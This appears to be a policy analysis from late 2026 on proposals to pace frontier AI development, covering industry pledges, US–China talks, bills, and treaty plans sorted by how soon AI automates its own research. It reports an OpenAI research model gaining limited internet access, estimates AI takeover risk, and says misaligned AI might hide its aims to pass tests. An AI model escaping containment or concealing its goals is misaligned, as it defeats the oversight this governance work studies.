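1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each company gives outside experts the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can inspect training as well as finished models and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
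2. *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Only the last two would limit the pace of AI. Embedded evaluators could check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, but only if the company had made one.

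Amodei stressed that pacing doesn't mean halting. He had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because, he said, the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought that with current models, an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

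Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised access for outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic but also rents it data centre capacity, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. After the essay, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked the government for a national law that would require testing and let officials block unsafe models, and for an end to sales of the most advanced chips to China (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

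The agreement was broad but vague. Altman said progress would remain rapid but slower than it could be, because safety measures have significant costs. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed any coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (2026).

### A summit and a voluntary accord

Trump responded at the United Nations on September 22. Roll Call reports that he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Chinese president Xi Jinping began a state visit to the United States the next day.

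Several American politicians and campaigners had hoped for an agreement on AI safety. Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

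If AI agents from a Chinese company broke into an American hospital's computers, officials could use such a channel to ask whether this was an attack or an accident before deciding how to respond. But the channel doesn't limit what either country builds. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) describes the summit as short on breakthroughs. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. Xi's statement is closer to Amodei's position, but Xi announced no restrictions on Chinese companies.

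On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under this two-page document, companies that train frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- monitoring of each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks other systems;
- an internal team that checks this monitoring;
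- an independent outside auditor;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of the four layers limits how fast the companies may improve their models. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. In *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

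Even so, the accord extended one part of Amodei's plan to companies that had not volunteered for it. Zuckerberg opposed a slowdown but accepted an outside auditor. But an auditor who visits once a year would learn much less than an evaluator who works in the building, and companies can interpret the accord's requirement as they like.

Trump signed an executive order the same day that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order gave his science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The White House said Xi had also agreed to the new term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The new term makes the debate harder to follow, because a government office that buys a chatbot is now buying "super intelligence", while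 members of Congress want to ban superintelligence in the older sense.

### Bills for the next Congress

On September 23, while Xi was in the country, Sanders and Casar presented their bill to ban superintelligence. Besides the ban and the pause, the bill would require companies to submit plans to a new federal department before developing advanced AI and to get the department's approval before releasing it. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

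The bill got a cautious reception even from people who want AI restricted. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said the two sponsors deserved credit but that a more measured approach was necessary. Casar acknowledged that some people in the tech industry and elsewhere opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

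Other proposals were less sweeping or less developed. Khanna was planning his own bill and also called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, announced a bill. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, proposed a joint select committee of members from both chambers to study the issue.

By November Casar had narrowed his aim. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that he called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. A narrower ban would be easier to defend against the objection that it would criminalize today's AI, provided its drafters use the strict definition of the term. Sanders was still urging the full ban in a Senate speech in early December.

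None of these bills had become law by then. Any that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The next Congress may be more receptive, because the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, as Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. But Trump can veto what it passes, and only two-thirds majorities in both chambers could override him.

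A federal law could also weaken the rules if Congress sets a ceiling, because states such as California couldn't enforce anything stricter. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei wants any federal bill to be mainly a floor, which would let states go further.

### What the companies did themselves

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on September 20, eight days after Altman endorsed pacing, and resumed on October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) attributes the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The pause shows that a leading company can stop at once and survive an eleven-day interruption, but OpenAI was responding to a fault in its own containment and resumed after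 dealing with it.

Anthropic let evaluators from METR into the company during the autumn, and they found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced two measures that affect the pace of AI development more directly.

One result was that Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security by then. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company moved staff to security and monitoring and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than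 a few months apart.

The other measure was a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic may lengthen its wait.

The effect of such a wait depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one, which the company can keep using in the meantime. Suppose research goes twice as fast with the old model as it would with people alone, three times as fast with the new one, and a new model arrives every six months.

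| Waiting period | Research done in the six months, compared with no wait | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 97% | About 5 days |
| 60 days | 89% | 20 days |
| 90 days | 83% | 30 days |

At today's pace, a 14-day wait makes little difference, but it would matter more if AI greatly shortened the time between generations. If Anthropic could train a new model in two weeks, a 14-day wait would double that time, and a 60-day wait would make it about five times as long. Amodei can reasonably call the wait a speed limit because it hardly affects a slow loop but restrains a very fast one. Its obvious weakness is that a company that improves one model a little every day might never have a "new" model to which the wait applies.

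The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that AI would reach a dangerous level six generations after RSI takes off, so six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop.

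Amodei still thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first. He wants Congress to mandate risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and speed limits that prevent full RSI, and to establish a wider framework for pacing frontier development. If the law set a waiting period for every American company, Anthropic could wait longer without falling behind its American competitors.

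### Responses abroad

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the agreement contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

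Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That would be very fast compared with earlier treaties. Even a framework finished at his deadline of November 2027 would come after the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's warning.

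### Binding rules, commitments and proposals

The table sorts the main results by how far they oblige anyone to act. The last column gives the number of days since Amodei's essay of September 12, although he did not cause everything that followed.

| Kind | Result | Date | Days after the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding on AI companies | None | – | – |
| Binding on federal agencies | Order to use the term "super intelligence" | September 29 | 17 |
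| Agreement between governments | US–China incident channel and dialogue | September 25 | 13 |
| Voluntary commitment | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | September 12 | 0 |
| Voluntary commitment | OpenAI's eleven-day pause | September 20 | 8 |
| Voluntary commitment | White House accord | September 29 | 17 |
| Voluntary commitment | Paris Call | November 9 | 58 |
| Voluntary commitment | Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | Announced November 30 | 79 |
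| Proposal | Sanders–Casar bill | September 23 | 11 |
| Proposal | Guterres's request for a global framework | November 23 | 72 |
| Proposal | Amodei's five principles for a law | November 30 | 79 |

Politicians and companies built on existing plans and events. Sanders and Casar had announced their bill earlier in September, and Xi's visit gave the two governments an occasion to agree on something. The quick results also required little of those who accepted them. Measures that would take away a company's position or a government's freedom to act remained proposals, except at Anthropic, which gave up at least six weeks.

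### Why no binding limit followed

People involved in the debate blame different obstacles, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

Rivalry with China has the clearest evidence behind it, because Trump cited America's lead when he rejected the earlier review order in May and again at the UN in September. Amodei shares part of this concern. He tied his call for cooperation with China to continued restrictions on chip exports, and promised that the United States could pace development without losing its lead. But if America is ahead "by a lot", as Trump says, there would be room for a short delay. Suppose the lead is four months, the estimated gap between the best closed models and the open ones. If all the American companies delayed by six weeks, they would lose about a third of that lead but still be ahead.

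A second explanation is that people don't trust the companies that are asking for rules. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. From the opposite direction, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that the concern may be sincere but opposes letting the industry police itself. Karpf's newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public offering. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, because supervisors can count on the government to punish a bank and METR has no such power.

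Anthropic did go public in November, while Altman had said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. Still, Karpf's distrust better explains why the voluntary steps satisfied so few critics. It can't explain why Congress passed no regulation, because it is an argument for regulation. Palihapitiya's version could do more to prevent a law, because legislators who suspect that rules would protect the biggest companies have a reason to vote against those rules.

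Antitrust law is a more specific obstacle, because competitors who agree to delay their products can break the law even if their motives are good. On September 18, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), also reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks on safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

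Three of the companies named in the suit still signed the White House accord 11 days later, along with Musk, and agreed to regular meetings. But the accord covers safety controls, and an agreement about speed would be legally riskier. Antitrust law therefore helps explain why the companies haven't agreed on a common waiting period. It doesn't prevent a company from slowing down alone, as Anthropic did, or Congress from ordering all of them to slow down.

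Disagreement and competition within the industry also held the companies back. Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown, and Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have disagreed about China and open-source AI all year. Even the companies that agree face what Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations describes as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that all of them slow down but none wants to do so alone and fall behind. Investors add to the pressure. AI shares fell in the days after the essay, and Anthropic's dropped below their initial price of $83 in late November. The Straits Times cites such pressure as a reason Anthropic chose 14 days when its chief executive recommends at least 60. Governments also have to consider AI investment, which could make up as much as 2.5% of US GDP in 2027, according to a projection Martin cites.

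Another, simpler explanation is that nobody had worked out what to enact. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) wrote on November 18 that no one knew what pacing meant or how to implement it, so opponents could attack plans that supporters didn't have, and supporters could promise benefits that no real plan would deliver. Amodei's September essay called for limits on the rate of progress, but his company didn't specify a number of days until 79 days later. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the public mood were in place before the proposal was. Leicht still expects governments to try pacing soon, and fears that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

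The president's opposition was probably the main obstacle to a binding law in the autumn of 2026. It would have blocked one even if the companies had been united, trusted and safe from lawsuits. He defended his position mainly by pointing to China, and a more detailed proposal would not have overcome his opposition by December. Such a proposal could help in 2027, when Democratic committee chairs will decide which bills get a hearing and a new incident might make a veto harder to defend.

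## Which strategies remain possible depending on what comes first

A serious incident or a new president could remove the political obstacles of autumn 2026. By then AI may be doing much more of the research, and some measures could come too late. There are four main cases:

- *Support comes well before the threshold.* Governments start serious work on restrictions at least three years ahead.
- *Support comes during the acceleration.* AI is already speeding up its own development, and the threshold is close.
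- *Support comes only afterwards.* AI has already crossed the threshold when governments start.
- *The threshold comes slowly or never.* Governments have decades, or some of the research always needs people.

The available measures range from a verified treaty, which requires several governments and years of work, to a small safety team inside a company, which requires neither. The options in between are a national law, an emergency government order, and a leading company using its lead to work on safety.

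### Greenblatt's Plans A to D

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how much political will they require. Each is meant to gain time for safety work before people hand AI research over to AI systems.

| Plan | Political will it assumes | Time it buys |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments agree internationally to slow AI development, and enforce the agreement | About 10 years |
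| B | The US government acts, without a strong international agreement | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company is willing to spend its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company cares, and the company gives it a little computing power | Almost none |

Under Plan C, a company six months ahead of its nearest rival could stop making its AI more capable and put its staff, chips and AI systems to work on safety instead. The rival would catch up after six months, and the company would then have to hand over to its AI or fall behind. Greenblatt expects the result to be "janky".

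The team in Plan D can't delay anything. It tries to get as much safety research as possible out of the company's AI systems and to make the handover plausibly safe. Segerie's *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes this as roughly today's situation, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. In Plan E, hardly anyone tries, and the main task is to build political will.

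This scheme has no separate plan for a national law. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that Greenblatt co-wrote, includes one called "Plan C+", in which American regulation slows the companies down without a treaty. The scenario recommends Plan A and describes how a deal between the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

### How much the risk figures can tell us

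Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems take control from people, at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. He has since raised the Plan A figure to about 19% and left Plan D unchanged. On his revised figures, moving from Plan D to Plan A would remove about 58% of the risk, compared with 84% on his original ones.

These numbers are judgements, because there is no record of past AI takeovers from which to calculate them, and well-informed people disagree widely. *AI 2040* tells one detailed story of Plan C, yet its co-writers' estimates of the takeover risk in that story run from about 20% (Greenblatt) to about 70% (two of his co-authors). Greenblatt's 20% is close to his 19% for Plan A, but the two estimates assume different conditions, so they don't show that a treaty wouldn't reduce the risk.

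Governments would probably agree to Plan A only if the danger had become obvious, and people might then be more careful even without a treaty. Some of the difference between the plans (45% versus 19%) may therefore come from that extra care rather than from the treaty.

Eli Lifland, another co-author, made his own estimates for plans that start in early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports them, along with the odds that five of the authors give each plan of happening. The second column gives the time between AI that can automate coding and AI that could take over.

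| Strategy | Time between the two | Takeover risk | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: the US sabotages Chinese AI development and spends the extra lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: American regulation | About 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead | About 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
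| D: race | About 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. Regulation gains about six months over the one-year race, and a company acting alone gains about five weeks.

Five weeks is much less than Greenblatt's 2 to 9 months, but it may be closer to how much lead a company could use. When the AI Futures Project checked its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, against events, it found the leading companies zero to two months apart, while the scenario had assumed three to nine. A company whose rival is two months behind doesn't have six months of lead to use.

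### Political will as something people can change

Segerie mainly criticizes Greenblatt's framework for treating political will as fixed. Anyone who takes today's low political will as given will prepare for Plans C and D, which is roughly what Greenblatt recommends. Segerie thinks advocates should try to raise political will instead.

Greenblatt's figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose the world is otherwise certain to follow Plan D, and a campaign creates a 10% chance of Plan A. The campaign would lower the overall takeover risk by 3.8 percentage points on his original estimates, or 2.6 on the revised ones. A safety team that made Plan D a tenth less risky would lower the overall risk by 4.5 points. The better use of effort depends on which of these is easier to achieve, and the figures don't measure that.

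The criticism is a fair warning against reading the plans as a forecast, but the framework can accommodate it. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh uses the same four plans to ask what would move the United States from Plan C or D towards A or B. He proposes improving the government's understanding of AI and preparing for an agreement with China. Both take time, and a government that becomes willing to follow Plan A only a year before the threshold can't simply give itself ten years.

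### A timetable from December 2026

Suppose that AI reaches the threshold at the end of 2028. This is also the median estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (July 2026). Suppose too that a treaty needs 36 months of preparation, which is faster than the Montreal Protocol, that a law needs 18 months, and that an emergency order needs six weeks. If serious work on all three starts in December 2026, they finish as follows:

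| Measure | In force | If the threshold comes at the end of 2026 | If it comes at the end of 2028 | If it comes at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | December 2029 | 3 years late | 1 year late | 1 year to spare |
| National law | June 2028 | 18 months late | 6 months to spare | 2½ years to spare |
| Emergency order | January–February 2027 | 6 weeks late | Nearly 2 years to spare | Nearly 4 years to spare |

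If the threshold comes at the end of 2028, work on the treaty should have started by December 2025, but a law would still be on time if legislators started by June 2027. If the threshold came two years later, there would still be time for the treaty. If it came two years earlier, the law would also be too late. Current forecasts differ by more than two years.

One veto, or one incident that distracts Congress, would be enough to use up the six months to spare for a law. Passing a law also doesn't guarantee that officials can enforce it. The United States passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). A law on automated AI research would need terms that are even harder to define.

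Whether governments have enough time therefore depends on the measure. On this timetable, if the threshold comes at the end of 2028, governments that start now have enough time for a law but not for a treaty. The next table shows what remains possible in each case.

| Measure | Support well before | Support during the acceleration | Support only afterwards | Threshold slow or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
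| Verified treaty | Yes | Only a crude first deal | Only if no country is decisively ahead | Enough time, but a weaker reason to sign |
| National law | Yes | Only if a draft is ready | Too slow, unless it already exists | Yes, with time to correct it |
| Emergency order | Yes, but rarely necessary | Yes | While officials can still shut down data centres | Yes, but hard to justify |
| Leading company spends its lead | Yes | For weeks or months | Only if its staff still control the AI | Yes, with less reason to |
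| Small safety team | Yes | Yes | Very little influence | Yes |

### If support comes well before the threshold

All five measures are possible in this case, and governments can combine them. Only this case gives the full Plan A a good chance, because verification takes years to build. Each side has to know where the other's AI chips are and what they are used for. Kokotajlo thinks this is feasible because about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare. He estimates that the verification hardware would at first cost less than $10 billion.

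Marsh argues that an early deal is also easier to check. China is learning to make more of its own chips, and every year of production adds chips that inspectors would have to find. He suggests a modest first agreement in which the two countries tell each other about their AI progress and verify each other's large data centres, without limiting what either may build.

A national law could come before the treaty. Kokotajlo now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules. He expects this to slow China as well, because much Chinese progress builds on American progress. If he is right, the United States would lose less by acting first than politicians fear, though China might still catch up during a long slowdown.

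Early support would also allow far more safety research. Lifland estimates that researchers would do about 200 person-years of work under Plan D and one million under Plan A.

An early treaty is vulnerable because it has to last. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to *AI 2040*, worries most that the deal would move too slowly and fall apart. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. According to a comment under Mowshowitz's *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the scenario's team gives roughly even odds that its imagined deal would dissolve or weaken badly before 2040, so the ten years in Plan A are far from guaranteed.

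### If support comes during the acceleration

This is the hardest case to judge, because governments would be most willing to act when they had little time left to plan. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht examines a similar period, between the widespread use of human-level AI and the arrival of superintelligence. He expects AI to become such a prominent issue that governments will consider drastic measures, some prudent and some potentially disastrous.

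Leicht gives three reasons why disastrous strategies might win. Office workers who lose their jobs could demand social programmes that the state can't afford for long, or crackdowns on AI. Countries without the best AI might fear falling behind for good and attack while they still can, as he thinks Germany did in 1914. Legislators may also understand the technology too poorly to write workable rules, and they could miss the most important issues if people are raising alarms about every issue at once.

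The Covid pandemic supports Mowshowitz's view that political limits can move very quickly. Within months, governments closed most businesses and paid out trillions of dollars, which would have sounded absurd in January 2020. He concludes that planning in January and February would have been extremely valuable, even though almost everyone would have dismissed it. IFP similarly argues that if serious AI risks appear and nobody has a careful plan, politicians may turn to something like a ban on data centres, which would slow AI research but also take away computing power that could help with other problems.

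Leicht's argument depends on the disruption having enough time to affect politics. He expects superintelligence to take years to reach and says his argument doesn't apply to a rapid intelligence explosion. Events could also happen in a different order from the one he describes. Kokotajlo points out that AI companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's. Job losses elsewhere depend on thousands of other firms adopting AI, which is slower, so the strongest public pressure might come only after the threshold. Hacking by AI agents can cause alarm sooner because it doesn't depend on those firms adopting AI.

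An *emergency order* is the government's most practical tool in this case. By August 2026 the Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of frontier models, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, so a government can intervene without waiting for Congress. But the administration hadn't specified its criteria, so companies couldn't know in advance what would satisfy it. Blocking a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally to build the next one, and that use matters most for recursive self-improvement.

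An order aimed at the feedback loop would need a different rule. In August the AI Futures Project tentatively suggested several. One would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A company that trains a new model every six months would always have to use its second-newest model or an older one for this work. Another would reserve, for example, 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety work that others can inspect, leaving 5% for everything else. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that leading companies spend around half their computing power on AI research.

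Legislators could still pass a *national law* in time if they had a good draft ready. One candidate in 2026 was a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The Institute for Law & AI opposes it in its current form, partly because it would override too many state laws, but thinks a similar bill with stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. Adapting an existing bill would be much quicker than writing a new one after an incident.

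A treaty with full verification would take too long, but the United States and China might manage a crude first deal. In *AI 2040*, the two governments agree in 2029 to declare their large purchases of AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and pause all new training. Companies can keep running existing models. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power.

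A deal in 2029 would be remarkably fast, but it might still come too late. The scenario assumes that AI research would otherwise become fully automated in 2030, a year after the deal. If Kokotajlo's median estimate of the end of 2028 is right, the same deal would come after the threshold.

A leading company could slow down immediately, but Kokotajlo argues that a few months of safety work would not be nearly enough. Misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so passing a test wouldn't prove that it was safe. Researchers might also have to stop several times and repeat a training run with a different design. A company might get more time if the government also held back its rivals. OpenAI says in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that no single company should decide the pace of AI.

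A *small safety team* can work whatever the government does. Segerie quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who now thinks that about 40 fairly simple precautions might remove much of the risk of misalignment. But Shlegeris has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will have time to adopt. A team that has those precautions ready before the acceleration starts could get more of them adopted than one that starts designing them during it.

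### If support comes only afterwards

Once AI has crossed the threshold, the remaining options depend on how long ago that happened and how fast AI has improved since. *AI 2040* describes a race in which superintelligence arrives about a year after AI becomes able to automate coding. If a law takes 18 months to enact, a government that started on it at the beginning of that year would finish about six months after superintelligence arrived. If chip shortages slowed progress, the same law might still be useful.

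An emergency shutdown remains possible while officials control the data centres, but it would be more disruptive because by then hospitals, banks and the government itself might depend on the same chips. Marsh therefore recommends preparing equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Without that equipment, officials might have to unplug the chips altogether, and companies would lobby hard against losing their main source of income.

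Marsh writes that whoever is ahead at this stage could hand over to superhuman AI, sabotage its rivals to gain time, or make a deal with them. He considers the first two terrible, because a handover would probably end in an AI takeover and sabotage could start a world war. But a late deal would be harder to reach than an early one. Inspectors would have more chips to find, negotiators would have less reliable information, and either side could lose far more by trusting the other.

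*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, suggests that more advanced AI could make enforcement easier by helping governments detect forbidden research. Its author thinks there is probably a modest period when AI is good enough to enforce a tenfold slowdown and the slowdown can still prevent disaster. Nobody would know exactly when that period began or ended, so a government that deliberately waited for it would be taking a large gamble.

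A leading company could also still use its lead to slow down and work on safety, but faster AI research would not give its staff more time to check that work. They would have to trust AI for most of it, even though the work was meant to establish whether they could trust AI. A small team would be in an even weaker position, because its best chance to influence the handover came before AI took over the research.

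### If the threshold comes slowly or never

Governments would have enough time for any of the five measures, but less reason to adopt the most burdensome ones. Mowshowitz, who wants governments to consider Plan A seriously, writes that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should reject it and say so plainly. In their view, a decade of restrictions would be a burden and wouldn't prevent a disaster.

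A treaty could even create a new danger, which Tom Davidson of Forethought calls the "dry tinder" problem. A shortage of chips might prevent a software-driven intelligence explosion, but a treaty that slowed research while letting countries keep building data centres would gradually end that shortage. If the treaty then collapsed, companies would resume the race with many more chips, and the explosion could happen after all.

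*AI 2040* answers this argument by proposing that the United States and China build their new data centres where the other could easily destroy them, so the extra chips wouldn't outlast the agreement. *Plan A by AI 2040* questions the argument because researchers would also have learned more about alignment by then, which might matter more than the speed of the explosion. Both replies are reasonable, but the first depends on governments destroying some of the most valuable equipment in the world.

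A national law fits this case better because legislators can watch how it works and correct it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate competently later. IFP similarly favours measures that are cheap or useful even if AI never automates its own development, such as better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics.

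If no acceleration were in sight, a company would have little reason to give up its lead, and an emergency order would be hard to defend. A safety team would still have plenty to do, since incidents like the Hugging Face break-in can happen even if AI never reaches the threshold.

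## Whether to slow down early or wait until the threshold is near

A government willing to slow AI development must also decide when to do it, and political will may last long enough for only one serious attempt. Some writers want governments to halt development as soon as they can agree to. Others would wait to pause until AI is about to take over its own development, and some would not slow it at all.

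### A halt as soon as governments agree

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, wants the earliest and longest halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for such a halt. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while companies keep selling the AI they already have.

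The treaty would limit training runs by the number of arithmetical operations they take.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No restriction |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Only with approval, under monitoring and with approved methods |
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used an estimated 20 times as much training compute as the upper limit would allow. Training runs of that size need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could look for. The coalition would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. The treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would have to run for years to reach the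 upper limit. At first, inspectors would need regular physical access to data centres to check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. Countries outside the treaty would face export controls and sanctions, and if those failed, the coalition could disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

Controlling chips would not be enough, because better algorithms need fewer of them. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, so in just over four years, developers could match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today while staying under the upper limit. The treaty would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could interview them and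 protect those who report violations.

How urgently the treaty needs this ban depends on where the reductions in computation come from. At the slower rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for small models, 1.5-fold a year, the limit would hold for about 11 years instead of four. But an average rate is a poor guide to sudden jumps, and the transformer alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

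Scher and colleagues make a strong case against waiting. Nobody can reliably predict when a new model will have dangerous abilities. Once a model can automate much of AI research, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a successor, which requires far more intrusive inspections. While governments wait, more states may build secret data centres.

This argument is partly out of date, because Claude already does part of Anthropic's AI research. The 2025 draft would let companies keep running such models. A coalition that adopted it today would probably need some of the controls on use that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

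### A slow decade

*AI 2040: Plan A* also starts before the threshold, with a US–China deal in 2029, but it lets AI progress continue until superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan aims to make development that might otherwise take a year last about a decade.

The deal prevents a runaway acceleration by blocking the software feedback loop. This takes four steps:

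1. *Monitored chips.* Each country moves its AI chips into data centres that the other can inspect. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander reports the scenario team's estimate that the two could locate 98.5% of existing chips.
2. *Open research.* Frontier developers publish their network designs, training methods and safety techniques. Each government can then object to what it sees, and the two may agree to ban it, as *Total research transparency would be nice* explains.
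3. *A shared ceiling.* The governments limit how capable models may be and raise the limit together. Most of the progress comes from additional chips, which take years to make, while better algorithms stay on the shelf if the governments consider them too dangerous.
4. *A long pause.* In the mid-2030s, when AI matches the top human experts, the ceiling stops rising. Companies then put vast numbers of these AI systems to work on alignment in closed data centres, with other AI systems monitoring them.

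Life would still change very quickly. 80,000 Hours reports that the economy in the scenario grows about 85% in a year, and that only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37.

The length of the slowdown depends mainly on how long a deal could hold. Alexander reports an estimate that even if the deal didn't collapse, a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could cause an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. According to a comment under *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, such a project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. Kokotajlo thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough for alignment if only people did the research, and he isn't sure it would be enough even with AI doing most of it.

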